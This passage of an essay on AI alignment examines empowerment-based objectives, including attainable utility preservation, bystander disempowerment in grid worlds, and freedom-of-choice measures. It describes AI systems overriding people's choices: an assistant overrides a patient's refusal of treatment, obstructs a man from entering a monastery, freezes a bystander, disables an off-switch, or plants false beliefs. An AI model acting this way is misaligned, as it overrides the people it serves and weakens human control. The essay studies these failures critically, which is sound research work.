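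The guarantee also applies only within a single moment. L combines many moments and many possible futures, so lasting gains to others can outweigh a brief or unlikely loss of someone's last choice. But the formula always leaves the system a permitted action. When the evening courses fill up, it still ranks the available actions, so the system can choose the least bad one.

Using the formula as a hard limit causes a problem when people are born. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people. If designers let the set grow, each newborn would add a positive number to the sum and lower P. Every birth would then violate a rule that human power may never fall, even if nobody else lost any options.

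### Penalizing changes in what the system can do

The method that Turner and colleagues proposed, attainable utility preservation, protects abilities with an ordinary weighted penalty. Besides its task reward R, the system has a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each of these, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that function. The system maximizes

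R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ is the weight on the penalty. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to achieve every goal that requires the equipment. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that interferes with many goals probably also interferes with the one the designers should have specified. The vertical bars mean that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Without them, the system would pay nothing for disabling its off-switch, which increases what it can do.

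They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each designed to test for a different kind of bad behaviour, such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. A version that could plan ahead and used 30 random auxiliary functions achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. A version that counted only losses disabled the off-switch. In another test, as few as five auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects.

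The results depended on λ. Reaching the goal gave the system 1 point and ended the episode. Because the system could do nothing after that, the value it could still attain on every auxiliary function fell to zero, which made the penalty exactly λ. When λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward and the system never finished the task. The side effects came back if λ was too small.

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think the task reward might be. But a fixed λ stays the same even when that judgment should change. A reward function may be reliable in the factory where the designers tested it but badly wrong in a hospital. The designers may also correct the reward function and so have more reason to trust it.

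It is also hard to find a safe value for λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can start with a high value and reduce it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values may be very narrow, so a single reduction could take the system from doing nothing to causing damage. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust the weight during use, raising it after failures and lowering it after safe actions, so that the failure rate stays near a chosen target. This works only for failures that people can detect and tolerate.

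The penalty also measures changes only in the system's abilities, so it can miss harm to the abilities of people around it. A crate stuck in a corner is out of reach for both, but a robot on wheels could block a staircase without losing any of its own abilities. Designers could replace each Q_i with C, a person's chance of attaining a goal. They would then have to penalize only losses, since penalizing every change would discourage the system from helping.

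### People the assistant does not serve

Even an assistant that protects its user's options can take them from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied bystanders, people who share a space with the user but whom the assistant is not trying to help. They define the disempowerment of a bystander as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

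where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. As the reference, the researchers used an assistant that acts at random.

The researchers built a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid, in which a simulated user and a simulated bystander walk to goal squares that reappear elsewhere each time someone reaches them. The assistant can move boxes that get in the way. The researchers generated 400 layouts on a grid of 25 squares, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to serve the user's goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although their appendix describes the goal as part of what this assistant observes. In the revised version of the paper, the assistant disempowered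 the bystander in the following shares of layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Serves user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only the boxes next to it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could do more. An assistant that served the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that freezing the bystander stopped its movements from interfering with the goal. The empowerment maximizer calculated the user's options by assuming that the bystander would move at random, which may have given it less reason to intervene. If so, the low figure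 of 27% depends on this simplification and might not hold with a more accurate model.

Empowerment maximization caused harm in other ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could move any box did not free them because the user would have gained nothing from it.

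This last case counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one took nothing away from the user. The percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help. They also come from small, crowded grids where the user started hemmed in by boxes, so they show that the problem can easily arise but not how often it would in an office or a hospital.

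Yang and colleagues tried one remedy, an assistant that maximizes the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on another 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, bystanders reached their goals more often and users less often. The researchers point out that nobody knows the right weights, and that the assistant would have to know what every bystander can do.

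### A limit that would protect bystanders

They did not test a hard limit. One of their examples, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, shows what such a limit would have to do. If no colleague could lose any options, the assistant could not book even one room. If each colleague could lose up to half a bit, ten managers' assistants could together take 5 bits from the same person. A floor avoids both problems:

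for every bystander: power after the action ≥ the smaller of the floor and their power if the system does nothing

With a floor of 1 bit, the assistant can book six of eight free rooms but has to leave two for a colleague to choose between. If only two rooms are free, it can't take either. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so the assistant always has a permitted action, though doing nothing may not be safe.

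This limit does not require a theory of welfare, because the system needs to know only what each bystander can do, not what they want or what would be good for them. The designers do need a view about which abilities matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a system that runs a chemical plant and has to minimize the mass of its waste, so it may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless waste. A floor measured in bits similarly ignores which abilities a person keeps. Someone who can no longer reach the fire exit but can still use two vending machines has 1 bit. The designers would have to name the abilities to protect, such as leaving the building or calling for help.

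Some harms do not reduce anyone's power at all. An assistant that writes cruel messages to a neighbour on its user's behalf may leave the neighbour able to do everything they could do before. To prevent this, the system has to consider how things go for other people. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term of this kind to the system's reward at the end of its task:

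Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0)), summed over the possible value functions V

Each V scores how well others can expect to do from a given state, s_0 is the starting state, and s′ is the final state. Because of the minimum, the system loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start but gains nothing by making them better off. To use the formula, designers have to supply P(V), the probability of each value function, which means estimating what other people care about and how much.

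Designers could set a limit on severe harm alone without deciding which theory of wellbeing is right. People who disagree about what makes a life go well would nearly all agree that severe pain or terror makes a bystander's life worse, so designers could forbid the system to cause either.

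## Whether the added term brings back the value-specification problem

Every design that adds something to empowerment requires someone to decide what else matters. There is a simple argument that this defeats the purpose of using empowerment at all:

1. Designers turn to empowerment because nobody can specify human values reliably.
2. A goal or welfare term has to come from somewhere, so either the designers specify it or the system learns it.
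3. A system that optimizes strongly will exploit any errors in that term.
4. A hybrid objective therefore has the very problem that led designers to empowerment.

The argument is strongest if empowerment involves no value judgments of its own. If it does involve some, the designers already have a value-specification problem, and what matters is how much the second term adds to it.

### One apple or eight slices

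*Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of an assistant cutting someone's apple into eight slices. The person then has more things to pick up but can no longer have a whole apple. Whether they have more options overall depends on which outcomes the designers treat as different, and the formula for empowerment doesn't settle that.

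| What counts as a different outcome | Whole apple | Eight slices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has any apple | 1 | 1 |
| How many eighths of the apple they have | 1 | 3.2 |
| Which of the slices they have | 1 | 8 |
| How many slices they have, or a whole apple, with time to cut it themselves | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Empowerment values are in bits and assume that the person can take as much as they like of what is on the table. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will cut the apple if its world model tracks only the number of slices. If the model also tracks whole apples and has a long enough planning horizon, the assistant will leave the apple uncut.

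Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, offer a way to decide which outcomes count as different. They study how voting rules and other procedures give people influence, and they treat two outcomes as the same for a person if that person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. If nobody cares which slices they get, the 256 possible combinations of slices reduce to nine amounts. But designers who use this rule have to specify which preferences a person might have, and these may well include a toddler's refusal to eat an apple that someone has cut.

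Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish freedom, a person's influence over outcomes that matter to that person, from power over others, a person's influence over outcomes that matter to other people. Channel capacity doesn't distinguish the two, so a remote control for the neighbour's heating adds as many bits as one for the person's own. To increase people's freedom without increasing their power over each other, an assistant would have to know which outcomes matter to whom.

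A system can learn its own model of the world, so designers don't have to write these descriptions by hand. But a learned model also draws some distinctions and ignores others. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of the model's level of detail among the things that could go wrong with their proposal.

Goal-based power can change when a model becomes more detailed, even if the person has no control over the new details. Suppose someone can choose either an apple or a pear, each final outcome counts as one goal, and ζ = 2. Their power is 1 bit. If the model then distinguishes eight varieties of apple, and chance decides which one the person gets, each variety has a C of 1/8. Their power falls to log2(1 + 8 × (1/8)²) = 0.17 bits, although nothing has changed for them. If they could choose the variety, their power would rise to 3.2 bits.

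In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham warned that single-state goals would not behave well as a model becomes more detailed. In 2026 they nevertheless suggested making every state a goal as one way to avoid drawing up a separate list. The choice of states in the world model would then determine what counts as a goal, so that decision would still have to be made.

### The settings of a power measure

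If designers do draw up a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world belong to at least one of them. A list could therefore contain 50 goals about different kinds of coffee and one about seeing one's children. Suppose a person can attain all 51 for certain. If they can no longer see their children, their power falls by log2 51 − log2 50 = 0.03 bits, the same amount as if they lost one kind of coffee. An assistant would increase their power by replacing the children's visits with two new kinds of coffee. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure in this way, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others.

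Their objective also has six numerical settings, which they call normative parameters.

| Setting | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| γ_h, the discount factor for people's goals | Goals that take a long time count for more |
| γ_r, the system's discount factor | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| ζ, reliability preference | Goals a person can reliably attain count for more, compared with uncertain ones |
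| ξ, inequality aversion | The people with the least power get more protection |
| η, aversion to inequality over time | Steady power counts for more than power that rises and falls |
| ρ, uncertainty aversion | The system tries harder to reduce uncertainty about future power |

These settings can change what an assistant recommends. For example, a person might have 2 bits of power both this year and next. A demanding course would leave them with 1 bit this year but give them 4 bits next year. With one person, ξ = 1 and no discounting or uncertainty, the assistant recommends whichever plan has the smaller sum of 2^(−η · power) over the two years. If η is 1, the sum is 0.5 without the course and 0.56 with it, so the assistant advises against the course. If η is 0.5, the sums are 1 and 0.96, so it recommends the course. An empowerment objective was supposed to let the person decide questions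 like whether a year of hard study is worth it.

The discount factor for goals raises a similar issue. With ζ = 2 and a factor of 0.9 per year, a goal that the person is sure to reach in one year adds 0.81 to the sum inside the logarithm, and one that they are sure to reach in ten years adds 0.12. The assistant would therefore give up six of the ten-year goals to protect one of the one-year goals.

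Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, but their proof for combining power over time leaves three possible types of formula. They choose the type that favours steady power because they want the system to have that incentive.

Heitzig and Potham defend the approach by arguing that it relies mostly on structural information: the actions available to people and the likely consequences of those actions. The system needs to understand what things mean to people mainly when it models their habits, their social norms and what they expect of each other. They hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so that designers need no data about what any particular person might want.

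This answers part of the problem well. A system with no beliefs about which goal a person has cannot be wrong about it, and people can inspect and argue about six numbers much more easily than a learned model of what is good for each of them. But designers also have to decide what matters, and they can't determine from structural information whether seeing one's children should count for more than a new kind of coffee. Heitzig and Potham criticize a rival approach, which protects a list of fundamental capabilities, on the grounds that the list is difficult to compile. Their own list of goals can be much longer and less selective, but someone still has to decide how to divide it up.

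### Why counting options seemed unavoidable

Economists who tried to measure freedom of choice ran into the same difficulty. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, without considering how good the options are. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
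- If two menus both gain the same new option, or both lose an option that they share, the ranking between them stays the same.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts options. For example, a menu of bus and train must offer as much freedom as a menu of taxi and bicycle. A bus alone offers as much freedom as a taxi alone, so adding a train to each makes bus and train equal to taxi and train. A train alone also offers as much as a bicycle alone, so adding a taxi to each makes taxi and train equal to taxi and bicycle. The same method works for any two menus of the same size, and the axiom about two options ensures that larger menus rank higher.

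For a single choice without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks menus the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, which they themselves called naive. The economist Amartya Sen objected that, by this standard, three terrible options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. An assistant that ranked menus this way would see no loss if three good job offers were replaced by three dreadful ones.

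Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the neglect of quality to the axiom about single options, which treats a menu with only a wonderful job and a menu with only a horrible one as equal. He allowed an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, and he dropped the requirement that removing a shared option preserve the ranking. The remaining possibilities were to count options, to count them only up to some maximum, or to treat all menus as equal, and none of these depends on the options' quality.

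Foster thinks the axiom makes sense if nothing is known about the options except that they differ. Once designers have some information about how good the options are, they need a reason to ignore it. Empowerment designers are in a slightly different position, because they may have information about what people want but not trust it enough to let a powerful system act on it. This is a reason to give the information little weight, but hardly a reason to value access to a prison as much as access to a university.

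### Options a reasonable person might want

Some philosophers defend counting bad options. Thomas Hurka argues that a person who chooses one of ten options also rejects the other nine, and is responsible for more of what happens. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, replies with the case of an employee whose boss offers her any lower salary she likes. She has more options than before, but it is hard to see what is valuable about the new ones. An assistant that maximizes her channel capacity would still count adding 15 lower salaries to her present one as a gain of 4 bits.

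In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed that a new option adds nothing to a person's freedom if, whatever reasonable preferences they might have, they would prefer something already available. Sen's example is a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox.

The effect of this condition depends on how many preferences designers regard as reasonable. Foster describes a measure that counts an option if some item on the menu is at least as good according to every reasonable preference. With a single preference, only the best item on the menu matters. If every logically possible preference is reasonable, the measure counts the options on the menu. A system that is certain of a person's goal and a system that maximizes empowerment are therefore at opposite ends of one scale, and designers have to choose a point on it.

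The people who write a list of reasonable preferences can also choose badly. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher because her society considers civil engineering, her first choice, unsuitable for women. If the list reflected what women in that society usually choose, it might leave out engineering, and an assistant that used it would not count Jill's exclusion from the profession as a loss. Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state must belong to some goal partly protects against this, because their list could not leave out engineering altogether. It could still combine all jobs into a single goal of being employed.

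Gustafsson identified a problem that remains even if designers agree on which preferences are reasonable. Suppose a person can buy insurance or go without it. Reasonable people disagree about which is better, but all of them would prefer free insurance to either. If a measure counts only the options that some reasonable person would choose, the original choice is worth 1 bit. Adding free insurance lowers the value to 0 bits, because every reasonable person would take it. An assistant that maximized this measure would therefore withhold the free insurance.

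Foster's measure avoids this result but has the opposite fault. Free insurance alone is at least as good as all three options, so it gets the highest possible score, and the assistant has no reason to offer anything else. Gustafsson proves that five plausible conditions on the value of freedom contradict each other in cases like this one. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only as a means to other things. Designers who agree with him would use an empowerment term only as a safeguard against errors in the rest of the objective.

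Designers who reject his conclusion can still try to measure freedom, but they have to make some judgment about the options. Comparing two menus requires no judgment only when one contains everything on the other, and most real decisions add some options while removing others. Empowerment therefore requires value judgments, contrary to the argument against hybrids, but they are relatively modest. Identifying which options somebody might reasonably want is easier than ranking them, and easier still than predicting which one would make a particular person's life go best.

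### How much more designers have to specify

The added term can require almost no extra specification or a great deal. If everyone agrees on a task, such as landing between two flags, designers can write a reward for it and check whether it works. For a hard limit on how much power a person may lose, designers can reuse their existing measure of power, but they must also choose a baseline and how large a loss to allow.

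Designers who use goal-based power also need little extra to infer goals. Their measure already contains a list of goals and a model of behaviour, so to apply Bayes' rule they only need to add a starting probability for each goal. Channel capacity includes neither the list nor the model, so a designer who combines it with goal inference has to supply both.

When the same model is used to measure power and infer goals, its errors can be more serious for goal inference. Suppose the model mistakes a smoker's habit for a wish, as in the earlier example of the terrace and the garden. A power measure will give a wrong estimate of how reliably the person could get to the garden. With a goal-inference term, the system will infer that they do not want to go there, and more data won't necessarily correct that error.

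Of the three additions, a welfare estimate requires designers to specify the most. Measures of power provide almost none of what it needs, so designers have to choose a theory of wellbeing or a compromise between several, find data that track it, and put the result on a scale that the system can compare with power measured in bits.

### What a strong optimizer does with an omission

The claim that strong optimization exploits errors has good theoretical support. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several attributes but the system's objective includes only some of them. Because improving one attribute uses resources that could support another, the system has a reason to take resources away from every attribute its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions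 under which continued optimization makes the person's true utility arbitrarily low.

This can happen after the assistant has at first helped. Suppose a person has 12 spare hours a week and benefits from paid work, exercise and time with friends. The value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. At first the person spends 2 hours on each and wastes the other 6, for a total value of 4.2. An assistant whose welfare estimate leaves out friends starts by dividing the wasted hours equally between work and exercise. The person now spends 5 hours on each of these and 2 with friends, so the total rises to 5.9. The assistant then moves the 2 hours with friends to work and exercise too, and the total falls to 4.9, although the assistant's own estimate still rises.

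The loss is moderate because a life without friends still has some value in this formula. If the value of friendship fell without limit as the hours approached zero, the person would end up far worse off than at the start. Stopping early would have avoided the damage, but the assistant cannot determine from its estimate when to stop.

Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to omit things too, and they think full maximization could push the omitted things to undesirable extremes. They therefore want the system to maximize softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r · Q_r), where Q_r is the long-term human power the system expects from the action. With β_r = 1, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is twice as likely to be chosen. With β_r = 10, it is about 1,000 times as likely. A lower β_r makes the system less likely to exploit an error, but more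 likely to choose the worse action when its estimates are correct.

They also predict that their system could misuse the measure by giving people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs would help them attain more goals. To discourage this, they suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the system's model predicts. This penalty is another added term. The researchers had set out to see how far empowerment could go alone, but they proposed the penalty because the measure left out something they cared about.

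### When an empowerment term protects what welfare leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that outcomes can improve if the objective takes the whole state of the world into account, or if people can update it over time. An empowerment term partly does the first, because it responds to anything that changes what a person can do. For example, it responds to friendship without mentioning it, since someone without friends has fewer people to call on for help.

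Suppose losing touch with friends would reduce the person's empowerment by 0.2 bits. Moving the last 2 hours to work and exercise raises the assistant's welfare estimate by 0.43 points. The assistant leaves those hours alone if λ × 0.2 is greater than 0.43, so λ must exceed about 2.1 points per bit. The empowerment term can protect something nobody thought to include, if losing it would noticeably reduce the person's options and the weight is large enough. This protection is indirect, because if the assistant could provide all the practical help that friends do, the person would lose no empowerment and the assistant would move the hours.

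The empowerment term gives no protection against harms that leave people's abilities intact, such as the constant ache described earlier. Suppose a patient recovering from an operation can either take a painkiller that makes them drowsy or go without it and stay alert. The pain is severe but would not stop them from doing anything, and the system estimates welfare from medical records, which show the same recovery either way. Without an empowerment term, the system rates both choices equally and may well offer the painkiller. Adding the term makes the welfare estimate's omission of pain more harmful, because the system now counts the drowsiness as a loss and the pain as nothing, and so advises against the painkiller.

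People who cannot act at all are in an even weaker position. If a paralysed patient has no way to communicate and no prospect of recovery, their power is zero whatever the system does, so an empowerment term does not reward relieving their pain. Adding a welfare term helps only if it can detect pain that the patient cannot report.

### How much each design risks

An empowerment term can also limit the damage from a mistaken second term. In a weighted sum, the system reduces a person's empowerment only if the other term rises by more than λ times the loss. A goal-inference term is an average chance of success, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can rise by at most 1. If λ is 0.5, no mistake about the person's goal can make the system take away more than 2 bits of empowerment in a single decision.

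Unlike empowerment, welfare estimates have no natural range. A person with 10 bits of empowerment can lose at most 10, so an empowerment term with weight λ can lower a plan's score by at most 10λ. If the system overestimates a plan's benefits by more than that, it may leave the person with no choice. Designers can cap the welfare estimate, but then they have to decide how much wellbeing the cap represents.

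| Added element | What designers have to specify | How badly an error can turn out |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Very little, if everyone agrees on the task | Usually no worse than failing at the task, unless the system uses the reward outside the setting it was written for |
| Inferred goal | Starting probabilities, and a list of goals and a model of behaviour if the power measure lacks them | The system may make the real goal impossible, but it takes away at most 1/λ bits per decision |
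| Welfare estimate | A theory of wellbeing, data that track it and a scale | There is no limit unless the designers cap the estimate |
| Hard constraint | A protected quantity and a limit, or a list of forbidden actions | Harm is limited where the constraint applies, but there is no added protection against anything it leaves out |

Task rewards are the safest choice where designers know the task. For open-ended help, an inferred goal is less risky than a welfare estimate because it requires fewer judgments and has a built-in maximum. But losing even 1 or 2 bits of empowerment can be serious if the person loses the option they cared about most.

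The argument against hybrids applies most strongly to welfare estimates, because they require the most specification and allow the worst errors. But the painkiller case shows that leaving welfare out altogether is also unsafe. A hard constraint against leaving treatable severe pain untreated would deal with that case, and the system would need only to recognize severe pain and know how to treat it. The designers would still have to decide what the system should do when a patient prefers the pain to the drowsiness caused by the painkiller.

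## Whether the added term brings back paternalism

Giving a painkiller to a patient who has refused it would be paternalistic. People disagree about when paternalism is acceptable, so it helps to have a definition that leaves that question open. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers one in *Paternalism* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his analysis, X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

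1. It interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Force is the most obvious kind of interference, but Dworkin also counts lying and withholding information that Y has a right to. The second condition covers people who never find out about the interference as well as those who object to it.

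The third condition needs some interpretation when X is an AI system, because it is unclear whether such a system has beliefs about anyone's good. But the system's objective can count as its reason for acting. A welfare term directs the system toward the person's welfare, a goal-inference term toward what they are trying to achieve, and an empowerment term toward their control over the future, which most people have an interest in. A system with any of these terms can therefore act paternalistically. The terms differ in how often they give the system a reason to interfere, and in whether the person's consent makes a difference.

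*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader version of the second condition, which an agent can meet just by acting with indifference to the person's values, preferences or desires. A system that maximizes only empowerment never considers what the person wants, so it meets this version whenever it interferes.

Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Dworkin explains the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him, because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

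Paternalists also differ in whether they override only people's choice of means or their ends as well. A weak paternalist would make people wear seatbelts if they prefer safety to convenience, because going without one defeats their own purpose. A strong paternalist would also put a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in their hair to safety.

### Four cases

The table compares what a system would tend to do under three objectives: empowerment alone, empowerment plus an inferred goal, and empowerment plus a welfare estimate.

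| Case | Empowerment alone | With an inferred goal | With a welfare estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toddler at the top of the stairs | Puts up a fence if it plans far enough ahead | Puts up a fence, or carries the child down | Puts up a fence |
| An addict who asks for help staying away from a drug | Locks the drug away, whether or not the person asks | Locks it away because the person asked, unless it mistakes the craving for the goal | Locks it away, whether or not the person asks |
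| A patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment | Overrides the refusal | Accepts the refusal if it is sure enough | Depends on the estimate |
| A person entering a monastery | Obstructs them | Helps if it is sure enough and λ is small enough | Depends on the estimate |

All three objectives favour the fence, though empowerment alone does so only over a long horizon. Suppose the fence makes the toddler's empowerment half a bit lower each day for 500 days, and a disabling fall would make it 2 bits lower each day for 25,000 days. Without discounting, the fence is worth it if the chance of such a fall is above 0.5%. For a system that plans only 30 days ahead, the chance would have to be above 25%. With a goal-inference term, the system might infer that the child wants a toy downstairs and carry them to it, which changes only how the child reaches the toy. Few people would object to any of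 this, because a toddler doesn't understand the danger.

When an addict asks for their drug to be locked away, doing so is not paternalistic, because they have consented. The harder case is when the same person demands the key later that evening. An empowerment maximizer compares one more option tonight with the options that addiction would take away in future, and neither the request nor the demand affects the comparison much. Dworkin describes people who reason similarly, restricting someone's autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run. Mill used this kind of argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery.

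A system with a goal-inference term treats the request to lock the drug away as evidence that the person wants to stay off it, and the demand for the key as evidence that they don't. The weight it gives each depends on its model of behaviour, as with the smoker who wanted the garden and kept going to the terrace. A system with a welfare term may lock the drug away from anyone who would be better off without it, including people who never asked it to.

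### A right to refuse that nobody may use

In the patient's case, pure empowerment can lead the system to allow refusal only when the patient is very unlikely to refuse. Suppose treatment would give the patient 100 more days, with eight things they could do on each day, or 3 bits. If the system also lets them refuse treatment today, they have nine options today, or 3.17 bits. If they do refuse, they lose 3 bits on each of the remaining 99 days, or 297 bits. Offering the option therefore adds 0.17 bits and risks 297, so the system will offer it only if the chance that the patient uses it is below about 1 in 1,700.

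Cannell defended this kind of result. In a discussion of his essay, he said that any successful way of aligning AI would prevent suicide, and that an empowerment objective passes this test. He imagined a contented man called Bob who develops a small brain tumour, caused by a cosmic ray, that makes him want to die. Bob would have said beforehand that he wanted someone to intervene, and he would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell added that people become suicidal because they are suffering, and that most of them would rather end the suffering and live if they could.

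This is a good argument for intervening in Bob's case, and a soft paternalist could accept it, since the tumour has changed what Bob wants and a cure would change it back. The argument is much weaker for a patient whose refusal reflects lifelong beliefs and whose illness is incurable. An empowerment maximizer treats the two cases alike, because both patients would lose all their options by dying.

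A goal-inference term can, in principle, separate them. If a patient understands the treatment and has calmly refused it several times, the system has strong evidence about their goal, and helping with that goal means accepting the refusal.

With a welfare term, the result depends on the theory of wellbeing. If the treatment is painful, an estimate based on pleasant experience may support the patient's refusal, while one that values extra years of life may not. Either estimate would be much the same for a second patient with the same symptoms who wanted the treatment. So a system that accepts the first patient's refusal because it predicts a miserable few months would also have a reason to withhold treatment from the second.

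### Entering a monastery

Suppose joining a monastery would reduce a man's empowerment from 10 bits to 4, because he would give up his money, his travels and the chance of a family. An empowerment maximizer would try to stop him.

Suppose the objective also has a goal-inference term, and the system is 90% sure that he wants to be a monk. For simplicity, assume that joining guarantees this goal and rules out every other, while staying out rules out this goal and guarantees any other. The goal-inference term is then 0.9 if he joins and 0.1 if he doesn't, so joining raises it by 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the 6 bits he loses by joining subtract only 0.6, so the system helps him join. It would do so at any confidence above 80%.

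The goal-inference term can rise by at most 1, so if the empowerment weight λ is above 1/6, losing 6 bits of empowerment outweighs any possible gain. The system then tries to keep him out even if it is certain that he wants to join. A large λ protects people when the system misreads their goals, but it also leads the system to obstruct them even when it has read their goals correctly.

A welfare term can oppose the goal-inference term. If the system predicts that life in the monastery will make the man less happy, the welfare and empowerment terms both count against his plan, and the system has more reason to interfere than with empowerment alone. If it predicts that he will be 5 points happier there, and λ is 0.5 points per bit, the welfare gain of 5 exceeds the empowerment loss of 3 and the system favours the monastery. But given the same welfare estimate, it would favour the monastery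 just as much for a man who had never wanted to be a monk.

One way to check whether a system respects a person's choice is to ask whether it would have acted differently if the person had chosen the opposite. A system with a goal-inference term usually would, but one with a welfare term would do so only if what the person wants affects the welfare estimate, for example because the designers define wellbeing as getting what one wants.

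None of these sums distinguishes obstructing the man from declining to help him. Locking the monastery's door and failing to open it score the same if he ends up outside either way. Only the first clearly interferes with his liberty, so designers who care about the difference would need to forbid obstruction with a hard constraint.

### An assistant that stood in the way

A system can interfere in this way even if nobody has programmed it with a view of what is good for the other party. In the experiment that Cannell cited, from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), the short-sighted assistant blocked another agent's tunnel even though it was designed only to give that agent more choice.

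The blocking closely resembles paternalism. The assistant interfered with the other agent, without its agreement, to preserve that agent's choices. Both were simple programs in a grid, so nobody was wronged, but an assistant with the same objective could do the same to a person.

The researchers also tested the empowerment method that Du and colleagues used in the lander game. It blocked the tunnel at horizons of both 3 and 12 steps, so planning further ahead did not fix the problem for every measure of options.

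Even with a good measure, a longer horizon helps only if the loss of options is temporary. An agent in a dead end can walk back out, and a system that plans far enough ahead will take this into account. A monk who has taken vows for life cannot easily leave, so a longer horizon only adds more years of reduced options to the loss. The same is true of the patient who refuses treatment, whose options do not recover over any horizon.

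### How a power-maximizing system would treat people

Heitzig and Potham examined how a system that maximizes goal-based power would behave in several simple situations. They derived some of these behaviours mathematically and hypothesized the others.

One result is the limit on the length of menus. In the model, a person choosing from k items gets the one they want with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

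so their power is log2(k · C^ζ). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, power is greatest when the menu has about 19 items. With 19 items, the person gets what they want 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 40 items, they get it 34% of the time and have 2.2 bits. A system that could offer 40 items would therefore leave out 21 of them.

This resembles weak paternalism, because the system restricts people to prevent mistakes in choosing, not because of what they want. But anyone who wanted one of the 21 missing items can no longer have it. The system also offers fewer options to people it rates as less reliable. For β = 1, the best menu has only two items. If the system underestimates somebody's judgment, it will restrict their choices needlessly.

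A gentler approach would be to show the items the person most likely wants first and leave the rest further down. This requires some belief about what the person wants, so a goal-inference term could reduce interference here. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call such changes nudges. One of their examples is putting healthy food at eye level in a school cafeteria. Dworkin notes that people disagree about whether nudges are manipulative, but a nudge does keep every item available.

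When the system asks for confirmation, it comes closer to soft paternalism, because it checks whether the person means what they said and then obeys. As people make more mistakes, the number of requests first rises and then falls, because people who often give wrong orders also often fail to confirm right ones.

However, Heitzig and Potham derived this result for a system that gives no weight to power in later periods. They point out that obeying an order with irreversible effects takes away the person's ability to change their mind, so waiting preserves the person's power for longer. A system that values future power would have a reason to keep delaying even after establishing that the order was not a mistake, though they still expect it to obey in the end.

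They also show that the system would make binding commitments about its behaviour if it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. An assistant could help the addict by committing to hand over the key exactly one day after any request. The addict could agree to this rule in advance, while thinking clearly, and the assistant would not have to decide during a craving which of the addict's wishes was the real one.

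One of the paper's hypotheses concerns self-harm. Access to something dangerous gives a person more options now but may take away many more later. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to provide such access only if it estimates that the person will most probably not harm themselves. They expect it to be even less likely to provide the means of harming others, but that would not be paternalism because it would protect other people.

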